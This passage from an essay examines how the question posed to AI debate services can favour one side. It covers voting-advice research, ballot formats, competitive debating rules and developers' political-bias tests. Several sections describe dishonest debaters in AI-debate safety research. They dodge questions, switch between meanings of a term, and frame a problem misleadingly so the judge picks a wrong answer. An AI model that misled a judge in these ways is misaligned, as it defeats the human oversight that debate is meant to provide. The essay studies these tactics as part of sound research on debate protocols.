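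This kind of influence works even on a single user with consistent preferences. In a debate between closing 16 streets and closing four, the resident who wants ten closed would find the two about equally bad and might choose 16. In one respect, a debate's question-setter has more power than the official in the model, who cannot change the fallback because the law fixes it in a referendum. The question-setter writes both sides and could set the 16 closures against "let traffic keep growing".

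The user is also freer than a voter, because rejecting 16 does not commit the city to four. The model depends on voters being unable to hold out for a better offer, but a user can hold out indefinitely. The opposing debater may also help by pointing out that 16 is far more than most residents want. But if the company publishes the votes, a narrow majority for 16 over four would look like popular demand for 16.

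### Half a million ways to choose the statements

A service that runs many debates also chooses which questions to ask, and this choice could affect a user's overall conclusion even if every debate had the right sides. The best evidence again comes from voting advice applications, this time from their party recommendations.

Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009), in *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, used data from the Belgian voting aid application Doe De Stemtest. Political scientists from four universities had written 50 statements for it, balanced them by topic and direction, and had the parties respond to each. A random sample of 1,000 Belgians then answered all 50. The application needed only 36 statements, which could be chosen in about 937 billion ways. Walgrave and colleagues drew 500,000 of these possible selections at random and calculated which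 party came closest to each respondent under each one.

The advice changed with the selection of statements, even though the respondents' answers and the parties' positions stayed the same. Across selections, the share of respondents whose best match was the Christian democratic alliance ranged from 5% to 32%. The share for the liberal alliance ranged from 0.3% to 23%, and for the far-right Vlaams Belang from 4% to 26%. Two of these selections share, on average, about 26 of their 36 statements, so replacing about ten was enough to produce gaps of this kind.

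The extremes were rare. The Christian democrats' share averaged 16% with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so about 95% of the selections gave them between 8% and 24%. The selection Doe De Stemtest actually used gave results near the average for every party. Walgrave and colleagues also counted only each person's closest party, so a tiny change in the scores could switch someone's advice to another party that suited them almost as well. But they chose the statements at random, and somebody who wanted to help one party could search for the selection that favoured it most.

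The advice also varied more when the simulations gave extra weight to the issues that each party stressed in its manifesto. The average standard deviation across the five main parties rose from 4.3 to 5.5 points. Many real applications use some form of weighting.

Existing applications can give the same person different advice. Walgrave and colleagues cite a comparison of two Dutch ones, Stemwijzer and Kieskompas, before the 2006 election. Only 43% of the people who used both received the same advice, though the two also calculated matches differently.

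It is also not obvious what makes a list balanced. Lefevere and Walgrave (2014), in *A perfect match?*, returned to the Belgian application and found that adding statements about classic left-right issues matched more left-wing voters to left-wing parties and more right-wing voters to right-wing parties. But these statements also favoured the parties with the most extreme positions on those issues, and leaving them out would have helped other parties.

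These applications combine the answers with a formula, but readers of debates don't. Someone who reads 20 debates on a site might forget most of them, so the effect on their general outlook could be much smaller. The effect could also be harder to notice. A user can see that a debate about banning cars leaves out the option of a charge, but would have to go through the site's whole archive to see that few of its debates are about housing. The wording moved users in Utrecht so little on average that the choice of topics may well matter more.

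### Ranking the options

The most direct way to fix a badly chosen pair is to include three or more answers in the debate. A service could present a separate case for each option (the ban, the charge and no change) and ask users to rank all three.

The result can then depend on how the service counts the rankings. Among the hundred residents, the ban leads with 40 first choices. Under instant-runoff counting, the policy with the fewest first choices drops out and its ballots pass to those voters' next choices. No change drops out first, its 25 supporters move to the charge, and the charge wins by 60 to 40. If instead 25 residents had put the charge first and 35 had put no change first, the charge would drop out first, even though it would still win head to head against the ban by 60 to 40 and against no change by 65 to 35.

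A service doesn't need to name a single winner, so it could publish the result for every pair. Users could then see whether any policy beats all the others. In the cycle example, the service would report that each policy loses to another by two to one.

Ranking three policies takes a few seconds, so most of the extra time goes to reading the third case. With six or seven options, users might also rank the lower ones carelessly, which would make some of the pairwise results unreliable.

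### The Swiss tie-break question

Switzerland has a ballot format for exactly three options. When citizens propose a constitutional change through a popular initiative, parliament can put a counter-proposal on the same ballot. Under the Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act of 17 December 1976 on Political Rights* (1976), voters then answer three questions, one for each pair of options: whether they prefer the initiative to the present law, whether they prefer the counter-proposal to the present law, and which of the two proposals should take effect if both pass.

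Voters can say yes to both proposals, which prevents parliament from defeating an initiative by adding a milder counter-proposal that splits the vote. The Liechtenstein National Administration's *The "double yes"* explains that parliament could do this before Liechtenstein adopted a similar rule. If 60 out of 100 voters want some change, but 35 vote for the initiative and 25 for the counter-proposal, neither has a majority and nothing changes. With a double yes, each proposal can get all 60 votes, and the tie-break question decides which one wins.

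The Swiss used this ballot on 8 March 2026 to vote on protecting cash in the constitution. Bloomberg's *Swiss Put Cash Into Constitution to Guard Against Its Demise* (2026) reports that 45.6% supported the initiative and more than 73% supported the government's counter-proposal. *Swiss reject “cash initiative” but support constitutional guarantee of cash supply* (Šedová, 2026) reports that 62.63% preferred the counter-proposal on the third question, the tie-break, which was not needed because the initiative had failed. A constitutional change also needs a majority of the cantons, the country's member states, so the people and the cantons can disagree on the tie-break. When they do, officials add each proposal's percentage of the popular vote to its percentage of the cantons, and the higher total wins, according to the Swiss government's *Cash initiative and counter-proposal*.

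Because voters answer all three questions at once, nobody can steer the result by changing the order. The format still gives the status quo a special role, because a proposal must beat it to pass. If the three groups of residents used this ballot, with the ban as the initiative and the charge as the counter-proposal, the ban would lose to the present law. The charge would pass, even though two-thirds of the residents prefer the ban to it. The ballot also has no place for a fourth option such as better buses.

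A debate service could easily copy the three questions. Users would say whether a ban would be better than leaving the streets as they are, whether a charge would be, and which of the two they prefer. They would have to read one more case and give two more answers than in an ordinary debate about a ban. But a user who would accept either policy could say so, and a user who rejects the ban would no longer appear to support the existing traffic.

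### Do more voices help?

In a multi-persona debate, an AI model plays several characters who discuss a topic from different points of view. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, built such a system with GPT-4 and compared it with ArgumentSearch, a search engine that finds articles and sorts extracts from them into pro and con columns. Forty students used both systems, on four topics each, while an eye-tracker recorded what they read. Each persona had a profession and a background, and users could edit, replace or delete personas. One participant, for example, picked teachers, students and administrators to discuss whether schools should ban TikTok.

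The researchers expected participants to pay more attention to opposing arguments with the personas than with the search engine, but found no significant difference. Participants spent about 52% of their reading time on opposing arguments with the personas and 54% with the search engine, after an adjustment for the number of personas on each side. Their beliefs moved slightly away from their starting positions with both systems, and the difference between the systems was again not significant.

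These averages probably overstate how well the personas did. Participants chose, on average, 0.91 fewer personas who disagreed with them than personas who agreed, and the adjustment removes the effect of that choice on reading time. Shi and colleagues also left out sessions in which a participant read only one side, which happened when the participant had picked only personas from that side. The search engine's two columns always showed both sides.

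Participants who chose more opposing personas changed their beliefs more. That may be because the personas persuaded them, or because open-minded people are more likely both to choose opposing personas and to change their minds. The personas may also have helped the participants most prone to favour information they already agree with, but this result fell short of statistical significance.

In interviews, several participants said the personas were easier to read and relate to than dense extracts from articles. They also found later rounds repetitive, and some trusted the search engine more because, unlike the personas, it linked to its sources.

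The personas added perspectives without adding possible answers, because all eight topics were yes-or-no questions and the researchers classed each persona as for, against or neutral. A shopkeeper, a bus driver and a wheelchair user could discuss a car ban without any of them defending a charge on cars instead. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) makes a related criticism of debates in which several AI agents work towards one answer. If every agent receives the same slanted prompt, each will interpret it in line with the slant. Adding agents then makes the answer more consistent but no less biased.

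Extra debaters are therefore most useful when each defends a different answer, and a service can limit how much the user has to read. With six policies, it could show a 150-word case for each, let the user pick two, and then hold a full debate between those two with 600 words a side. The user would read 2,100 words, compared with 3,600 if all six had a full case. Someone with a clear favourite would read the full cases for it and its strongest rival. The main risk is that the user would drop a good policy early because its summary was unappealing.

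## Can a neutral wording still favour one side, and may the debaters contest the question?

A service can pick two serious options, word the proposition plainly and still give one debater much more to do than the other. For example, "Every step of the city's plan for a car-free centre is safe" contains no loaded word. But the debater defending it has to show that the street closures, the delivery hours, the ambulance routes and everything else in the plan are safe, while its opponent needs to find only one unsafe step. Even if every step is safe, the opponent can still win if the defender runs out of space before covering them all.

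### Five facts and three turns each

Kovařík and Carey call questions like this unfair, and they use a model to show how the imbalance works. Suppose a claim is true if five independent facts all hold, and false otherwise. All five do hold, so the claim is true, but the judge starts by giving each fact a probability of one half. Each debater may reveal three facts. Neither gains by lying, because the judge could check a false statement and penalise it.

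The judge's starting probability for the claim is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. It doubles each time the honest debater reveals one of the five facts.

| Relevant facts revealed | Judge's probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 |

The honest debater has only three turns, and its opponent uses its own three to state irrelevant facts. The judge ends up giving the claim a probability of 0.25, which is closer to "false" than to "true", so the wrong answer wins. Neither side has said anything untrue, and the honest debater has made the claim seem eight times as likely as it did at first.

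Kovařík and Carey prove that debates in their model lead to the truth when each side has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact. With K facts and N turns each, where N is no larger than K, the honest debater leaves the judge's estimate at (1/2)^(K − N). Having one turn too few can make the result completely wrong.

Everyday propositions have this structure when they contain words such as "every", "no" or "never". Propositions containing "safe" often have it too, because a plan is safe only if none of a long list of things goes wrong. Reversing the proposition doesn't help, since "At least one step of the plan is unsafe" leaves each debater with the same work. A polarity-pair test could therefore show no gap.

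A single objection can also take more work to answer than to raise. In the model, a dishonest debater can raise an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, and the honest debater then has to spend one or more turns explaining the solution. For example, a debater can claim in one sentence that ambulances will get stuck behind the bollards, but the other needs a paragraph to explain which bollards retract and who controls them.

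Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the speaking order, because a debate's outcome is probably far from the truth if the order makes a large difference. This check would expose a question on which each new fact reverses the judge's opinion, such as whether an even number of councillors support the ban, but not the five-fact problem, where the judge ends at 0.25 whoever speaks first. A longer debate would expose that problem, since the honest debater wins with five turns. A service could run a longer version in the background and see whether the winner changes.

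It could also split the claim into five short debates, one for each fact. The user would then have to combine the results, which is easy to get wrong. Someone who is 90% sure of each of five independent facts should be only 59% sure that the whole plan is safe.

### Who has to prove the case?

One side can also have an advantage if the user accepts it whenever the arguments are inconclusive. The burden of proof is the duty to make a case, and a presumption is the position that stands until somebody meets that burden. Suppose a resident finishes a debate thinking it 60% likely that a car ban would do more good than harm. The ban's defender wins if they had to show that it would probably do more good than harm, but loses if they had to show this beyond serious doubt. The proposition "The city should ban cars from its centre" does not specify which standard applies.

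A presumption can be reasonable. If a bad ban would do three times as much harm as missing out on a good one, the resident should want to be more than 75% sure before supporting a ban. Another resident who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad need only be more than 50% sure. A service that builds one of these standards into its summary favours a side, so it should at least state the standard next to the proposition.

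At the World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC), an annual tournament for national school teams, the wording of the motion determines what each side must prove. According to WSDC's *Speakers' Briefing*, if the motion is to ban cosmetic surgery, the proposition must show that a ban is right in general, and the opposition that it is wrong in general. If the motion is that democracy is the best system for all countries, the proposition must prove it for a significant majority of cases. The opposition must show a significant minority of exceptions, so a single exception is not enough.

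This convention would remove much of the imbalance in the five-fact debate, but it would be a bad rule for debating whether a traffic plan is safe, because one blocked ambulance route could kill someone. The right burden for each side depends on what the user needs to know, and sometimes one side should have more to prove than the other.

The judge in the five-fact example effectively presumes that the claim is false and ignores the fact that debaters choose their evidence. A more careful judge would notice that the opponent could have won by revealing one false fact and never did. If the honest debater presents the first three facts on the list, the chance that the other two both hold is 0.25. If the opponent would have exposed a false one 90% of the time, its failure to do so raises the probability of the claim to about 0.77. The judge should favour the claim whenever that rate is above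 two-thirds.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes rules that put the burden on the critic. The judge had to assume an argument was correct if the other debater could not show a flaw in it. This helps an honest debater with a long list to prove. But a dishonest debater could construct an argument so large that its opponent could not find the error, even knowing there was one. Neither this presumption nor the opposite one is safe for every question.

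A third possibility is to let the judge withhold a decision. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a protocol that does not require a verdict when neither side has made a clear case. A "neither" verdict would give users the same freedom.

### What happened when people debated physics

The rules Barnes and colleagues describe came from trials at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. People stood in for the AI debaters and argued about short, tricky physics problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

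The first debates, held in free text, did not work reliably even when clever judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. They could also take control of how the debate broke the problem into parts, choose a misleading breakdown, and then make claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who only attacked these claims seemed to do worse than one who made their own argument.

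Something similar could happen with a neutral proposition about cars. If the first debater treats the ban as a question about shop sales, and its opponent replies with better sales figures, the user may end up judging the policy by sales alone. To address this problem, Barnes and colleagues had both debaters present a constructive argument at the same time, before either attacked the other's. In a debate about cars, this would let the second debater build its case around air quality or access for disabled residents.

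Some of the questions were also underspecified. Even experimenters who knew the subject missed this until the team was preparing dishonest arguments and realised that there was a reasonable case for a different answer.

Ambiguous terms caused trouble within the arguments too. In a problem about an iceberg containing air, one debater claimed that the iceberg's displacement increased when the air escaped, so the surrounding water would spill over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. One meaning made the first half of the argument true and the other supported the second half, so the debater could switch between them. The team addressed this with cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent that has not seen the later arguments. The team had to approximate this with people, but a service can easily rerun an AI from an earlier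 point in the debate.

These are the team's impressions from running debates between humans, not measured effects. Still, the team identified a weakness that balanced wording cannot remove, because debaters keep shaping the question after the service publishes it.

### How competitive debaters dispute a motion

Competitive debating has long had to deal with teams that define the question to suit themselves. At the World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC), the first speaker for the proposition defines the terms and must do so fairly. A definition is unreasonable if it distorts an obvious meaning, leaves the opposition nothing to argue, or arbitrarily narrows the debate to one place or time. For instance, a team supporting cosmetic surgery cannot limit the motion to burn victims.

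The opposition can accept a bad definition, broaden the debate back to the words of the motion, or formally challenge the definition. A challenge must come in the first opposition speech and include a better definition. The opposition may then argue that the proposition's case fails even on its own definition. A successful challenge does not automatically win the debate, since judges count it under strategy, which carries 20% of the marks.

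For debates with one hour of preparation, WSDC's *Tournament Committee and Debate Rules* (2025) also let a team that is unsure what the motion means ask the organisers to clarify it during the first 15 minutes. Its opponents must receive the same answer.

American policy debate, a format used in schools and colleges, gives debaters more ways to dispute the question. The table shows how some common ones apply to the car ban.

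| Move | What the debater disputes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional challenge | The other side's reading of a word | "Cars" cannot mean only diesel cars |
| Topicality | Whether the other side's plan fits the motion | Closing one street on Sundays is not a ban from the centre |
| Counterplan, or counter-model at WSDC | The alternatives under comparison | A charge would work better than a ban |
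| Kritik | The assumptions behind the case | The plan treats streets only as routes for traffic |

A counterplan can bring an excluded option back into the debate. WSDC requires it to be incompatible with the proposition's plan and to use no more resources than that plan. A charge for driving into the city centre is incompatible with a ban on driving there, because the city cannot charge drivers to enter if it has banned them. Better buses are compatible with a ban, because the city could introduce both. The incompatibility requirement stops the opposition from winning with a good idea that is no reason to reject the proposal.

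The motion can also rule out a counterplan. If the motion is that the house prefers one thing to another, the opposition must defend the second thing and cannot propose a third. Whoever writes "The city should ban cars instead of leaving the streets as they are" therefore prevents either side from arguing for a charge on driving, even if the rules normally allow counterplans.

### Do win rates show that a question was fair?

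Tournaments can check afterwards whether a motion was balanced by counting each side's wins, because many pairs of teams debate it at once. WSDC's *Motion Statistics* (2025) lists 28 or 29 results for each of the eight preliminary motions. The proposition won 16 debates and lost 13 on whether European countries should gradually withdraw from NATO, a motion the page labels "probably balanced". The proposition won 9 debates and lost 20 on whether the Holy See should recognise China's underground Catholic church.

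Tabbycat's *Standings Rules* explain the test behind such labels in Tabbycat, a program for running tournaments. It starts from the assumption that both sides win equally often and calculates a chi-squared statistic, which for two sides is

χ² = (proposition wins − opposition wins)² / number of debates

For 9 wins and 20 losses, the test statistic is 121/29, or about 4.2. A fair motion would score above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so this motion counts as imbalanced at the 5% level. But even if all eight preliminary motions had been fair, the chance of at least one scoring above 3.84 would have been more than one in three.

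A good result is also weak evidence of fairness. If one side truly wins a motion 60% of the time, a test with 29 debates would detect the imbalance only about one time in five. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 200 debates. The stronger teams may also happen to draw the same side.

Some tournaments let teams veto motions, and Tabbycat applies the same test to the vetoes, assuming that teams reject the motion that suits them least. At Australs, a university tournament, *Motion Statistics* for 2025 records 16 vetoes by negative teams and none by affirmative teams for the motion that single-sex schools are in girls' interests. The affirmative won seven of the nine debates. On build-to-rent housing, however, affirmative teams cast 14 of the 20 vetoes but won six of the seven debates. Seven debates are too few to prove much, and the affirmative teams that didn't veto the motion may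 have been those with good arguments for it.

In US Public Forum debate, the teams flip a coin. The winner chooses either a side or the speaking order, and the loser makes the other choice, according to the National Speech & Debate Association's *Competition Events Guide* (2017). If the winner thinks the motion is lopsided, it can take the better side, and the loser gets some compensation by choosing the speaking order. A debate service could let its AI debaters make the same choices and record them. If different models nearly always picked the same side, the service would know before any user read the debate that the question might favour that side.

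Unlike a tournament, an AI service can repeat a debate hundreds of times and make the same two models swap sides. But its results are harder to interpret, because tournament organisers want each side of a motion to have an equal chance, whereas a user wants the better-supported side to win. If laboratories have found lethal amounts of pesticide in the fish, the AI arguing for pesticide ought to win nearly every time. Lopsided results should therefore prompt someone to review the question, but a service that discarded every lopsided question would keep only those on which its judge cannot tell which side is stronger.

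### An AI that disputes the question

AI systems can already make all of these moves. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepDebater, which runs a full policy debate with teams of AI agents and a database of more than three million pieces of evidence. Separate agents prepare topicality arguments, counterplans and kritiks for the negative side.

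In a sample debate, the resolution was that the United States, Canada and Mexico should form a union "similar to the European Union". The negative argued that the affirmative's plan went too far to count as similar, partly because it would integrate the countries' energy systems. Its counterplan was closer cooperation without new shared institutions, and its kritik was that such institutions would continue to exclude Indigenous nations. The AI judge voted for the negative and accepted all three arguments.

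A reader who wanted to know whether the three countries should unite would probably care about the kritik and the counterplan, but not about the topicality argument, since a union could be a good idea whether or not it resembled the European one. The judge also accepted a complaint that the affirmative had unfairly made the negative's counterplans depend on the plan. The affirmative had replied that its plan was fixed and that the negative chose its own counterplans, which seems a good answer. So disputes about procedure contributed to a verdict that a user might take as a judgment on the union.

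An AI judge decided 20 simulated debates between DeepDebater and material written by people. DeepDebater won nine of ten as the negative and eight of ten as the affirmative. A difference of one debate does not show that the negative's extra moves helped. The judge often credited the system's evidence and detailed rebuttals, but Roush and colleagues warn that their agents may prefer arguments that are strategically strong but poorly supported. DeepDebater disputes the question because its designers assigned agents to do so, and this is weak evidence of whether an ordinary debater would notice a bad question unprompted.

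### Should debaters be free to reject the proposition?

Debaters may be the first to examine a question closely, as the underspecified physics problems show. Suppose the proposition is "The city should bring back free parking in the centre", but the centre has never had free parking. A user could vote either way and end up believing that it had. The debater against the proposition has a reason to correct the mistake, while the one in favour gains by not mentioning it.

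It is uncertain whether current models would notice a false assumption in the question. In the mathematics experiment by Kim and Jung, even strong models sometimes picked an answer from a list of wrong ones, but this is only a rough comparison because the experiment didn't test false assumptions directly. A debater that can search for evidence and is trying to defeat the other side is better equipped to find a mistake than those models were, and has more reason to look for one.

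Debaters should probably be told explicitly that they may contest the question, since a plain instruction to abstain greatly reduced one model's errors in that experiment. A service could tell both debaters to check the proposition for false assumptions, unclear terms and missing alternatives before they argue. Hard Prompts does roughly the opposite by forbidding its debaters to comment on the format.

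A debater who is losing may blame the question even when nothing is wrong with it. In an invented example, 10 of 100 propositions are flawed, and debaters challenge nine of those. If they also challenge half of the 90 sound ones, only nine of the 54 challenges are justified, and users will learn to ignore them. If the rules reduce unjustified challenges to 5% of the sound propositions, two-thirds of all challenges are justified.

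Competitive debating offers ways to discourage bad challenges to the question. A debater should have to make any challenge in its opening statement, before it knows how the argument is going, and propose a better wording. It should then still argue its side of the original proposition, as WSDC teams do when they argue that their opponents' case fails even on the opponents' own definition. A debater with nothing to say about cars then could not avoid the subject by disputing the word "ban".

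Barnes and colleagues considered a subtler kind of evasion, in which a debater refuses to call a claim true or false because it is "framed in the wrong way". That answer is sometimes correct, so they proposed allowing it, but the debater could not then use the claim in its own argument, and its opponent could quote the refusal to the judge. Applied to a proposition, the rule would stop an AI from calling "safe" meaningless at the start and concluding at the end that the plan is unsafe.

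Stopping a debater from switching to a position that is easier to defend requires a different restriction. An AI assigned to oppose a car ban might prefer to defend free public transport, which is popular and compatible with a ban. WSDC requires a counterplan to be incompatible with the original proposal. This rule would prevent the switch but still allow the charge. The debater should also have to name its alternative at the start and keep to it, so that its opponent has time to reply.

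Someone still has to decide whether a challenge is right. Kovařík and Carey mention a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warn that it could be harder to judge than the first. For most users, a short challenge and a short reply above the main debate would be enough. If the opponent accepts the challenge even though the original wording helps its side, that is fairly good evidence of a flaw, and the service should correct the proposition before the debate begins. Two copies of one model could share a mistaken objection, so the page should still show the original wording next to the new one.

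## Should the user, the company or an AI write the proposition?

Somebody has to write the proposition before the debaters can challenge it. In a service open to the public, the writer could be the user, the company that runs it, an AI that takes no part in the debate, or the two debaters by agreement.

### The user's own question

The user knows what decision they face. A resident who cannot walk far may want to know whether they could still reach the clinic under a car ban, and a shopkeeper may want to know about deliveries. A company writing one proposition for everybody would probably ask neither question. People who use a debate to make up their own minds also have a fair claim to choose the question, and they have no motive to deliberately deceive themselves.

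Users can still slant the proposition by accident. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) tested whether people search for information in terms that suit their existing beliefs. They ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants, mostly on web searches. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as nuclear energy and crime, then wrote search terms. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Most terms were neutral, but 9% to 34% leaned one way, depending on the topic, and these tended to lean towards the writer's own belief.

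The link was stronger when 713 people each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. The correlation between belief and search term was 0.34, so beliefs accounted for about 12% of the variation in how the terms leaned. Only 8% of them said they had wanted to confirm their beliefs, which suggests that most slanted questions are unintentional.

Leung and Urminsky gave 1,658 people one of two opposite search terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the term they had used, by between 0.29 standard deviations (crime rates) and 1.39 (nuclear energy). In a follow-up, 251 people all saw the same page of results about caffeine but thought they were seeing the results of different searches, and their beliefs did not detectably differ. The search terms therefore seem to have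 changed beliefs by changing what people read. If debates work the same way, a slanted question does harm mainly by changing what the two AIs talk about.

Chatbots had the same problem. Another 774 people each read ChatGPT 3.5's answer to one of two opposite queries. The answers acknowledged the other side, but the two groups' beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy still ended up about half a standard deviation apart. A debate should do better because it gives the other side equal space, but both AIs still answer the question the user typed. If the resident types "Is the car ban killing local shops?", both will argue about shops, and neither has much reason to mention air quality.

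The user's wording is also only one reason why beliefs persist. In a study of 751 people, some searched for caffeine's effects in their own words, and the rest used a term that covered both benefits and risks. Among those who used their own words, someone who started one point more favourable to caffeine than another person ended up 0.64 points more favourable. With the balanced term the difference was 0.55 points, so better wording removed only a small part of the influence of earlier beliefs.

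Users did not correct the slant well on their own. In a small study, a second search made no detectable difference. Asking people beforehand to imagine what the opposite search would have found narrowed the gap between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

Changing the system's answers was easier. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot about age and mental ability. They instructed the chatbot to give half of the people the most relevant answer and the other half an answer of the same length that covered several perspectives. The second group had a more positive view of older people's abilities afterward and found the answers just as useful and relevant. The study measured beliefs, not accuracy, so it does not show that the broader answers brought people closer to the truth.

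A service can pick up a slant that the user never typed. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test with 160 ChatGPT users in five US states, just before the November midterms. The users asked the same election questions in their own accounts with the memory feature on and off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, mainly through changes in emphasis. The effect is small and the analysis preliminary. A debate service could avoid this slant by hiding the user's history from the model that frames the question, just as it might hide the user's identity from debaters that would otherwise choose a stance to please the user.

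### What the companies' neutrality tests measure

Unlike a single user, a company can try ten wordings on thousands of people, drop the ones that shift the vote, and publish its methods. Journalists and regulators can then check its archive of propositions against its stated policy, whereas nobody checks a question that one person types in private.

AI developers already test their models for political slant. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposing political positions, for example one about Democratic healthcare policies and one about Republican ones. A grading model checks whether the two answers are equally thorough and well supported, whether they acknowledge the other side, and whether the tested model refused either request.

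Even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic gave its Claude 5.5 models 99% in October 2026.

The grader in the 2025 test was itself a Claude model. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs, compared with the 85% agreement Anthropic found among people in a similar exercise. But the graders did not always apply the same standard of even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the prompt asked.

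For a debate service, the more important limit is that Anthropic's testers chose both positions in every pair. A model that defends the Democratic and Republican healthcare plans equally well gets full marks, even if a third plan that never comes up would suit most patients better. The test is a good check on two debaters who already have their sides, but it can't check whether those sides were well chosen.

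OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer, because its test varies the question. It covers 100 topics with five questions each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias. One is escalation, in which the model adopts and amplifies the political stance in the question. Another is asymmetric coverage, in which the model leaves out legitimate perspectives when the user did not ask for a one-sided answer.

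OpenAI's models stayed close to neutral on neutral and mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal questions increased bias the most. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than their predecessors', and OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed any political bias. That figure partly reflects how rarely people ask slanted political questions, so it may be a poor guide to a service where people come to argue about politics.

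The five questions on a topic differ in content as well as wording. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The mildly conservative one is "What are the biggest costs of an open US border with Mexico?", which assumes that the border is open and covers only costs. OpenAI takes such a question as given and scores the model's response. If a service used the same question for a debate, the rule against asymmetric coverage would not help much, because each debater is asked to argue only one side.

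Some of the companies' written policies cover more than their tests do. Anthropic wants Claude to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones and to present several perspectives where there is no consensus. A Claude model that followed those rules while writing propositions would avoid many bad ones. But Anthropic does not require developers to follow them in products built on Claude, and a debate service could be one of those products.

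The US government's demands also concern answers. Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, told federal agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The memorandum carries out an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. Agencies may ask a seller for the results of bias tests, including tests with paired prompts. The Department of Energy (2026) has since applied the memorandum to its own contracts. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, and it does not cover services that companies sell to the public.

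Under the memorandum, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A slanted proposition might be allowed because the user typed it and so prompted the slant or, if the company wrote it, because the slant is visible at the top of the page. A missing third option is harder to see, but leaving it out is not obviously a partisan judgment in the model's output. One provision could apply to question-setting, since it lets agencies ask for the standing instructions that tell a model how to handle matters open to interpretation, which would include any instructions for writing propositions.

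### Whose interests does the company serve?

A company has its own stake in some questions. An AI developer that runs a debate about AI regulation could choose between "Should the government license AI developers?" and "Should AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause?", and it may strongly prefer that its users spend their time on one of them. A service that earns its money from clicks also has a reason to pick the two positions that will produce the angriest debate, because an argument over whether to ban traffic or leave it unrestricted is more entertaining than one about the price of a permit.

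Owners can have political aims as well. Researchers led by a team at Chalmers had six language models carry out 77 kinds of writing task on 107 Swedish political issues before the 2026 election, producing about 148,000 texts. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), five of the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender, and the researchers noted that its owner, Elon Musk, has said he wants it closer to his own views. Yet Grok 4 had scored 96% on Anthropic's test. The two studies used different versions, countries and measures, so they don't contradict each other, but a high score on one neutrality test doesn't establish that a model is neutral.

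Governments can pressure companies too. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its test while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against what it called "woke AI". The test may be sound, and Anthropic had reported on political bias since February 2025. But a company that depends on government contracts may hesitate to choose a proposition that the government dislikes.

A company could extend these tests to cover the question itself. It could send its question-writing model the request "I drive to work. Set up a debate about the car ban", then send it again with "drive" changed to "cycle". If the driver gets "Should the city scrap the ban?" and the cyclist gets "Should the city extend the ban?", the model is tailoring the question to the user. The company could also ask people with different views whether either side of each debate matches their own. If many answer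 "neither", that would suggest the debate excludes an option.

### How many positions can an AI think of?

A separate AI can turn a loaded statement into a plain question, and the experiments on flattery suggest that this helps. It can also list positions the user has not considered, though its usefulness there depends on how many it misses.

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people on 195 debates from Room for Debate, a *New York Times* series that ended in 2018. For each debate, the newspaper had asked several invited writers a question, and they wrote 1,039 short essays in all. The question had two clear sides in 97 debates and was open-ended in 98. The researchers gave the same questions to five models: GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax. They extracted the main argument of every essay and had another model judge which arguments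 substantially overlapped. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 pairs by hand, and the judging model agreed with each of them on 93%.

Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique, meaning nobody else in the same debate made substantially the same one, compared with 3.4% among the models. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models answered that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers also argued this. Others argued that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, or that religious purification is a search for the sacred.

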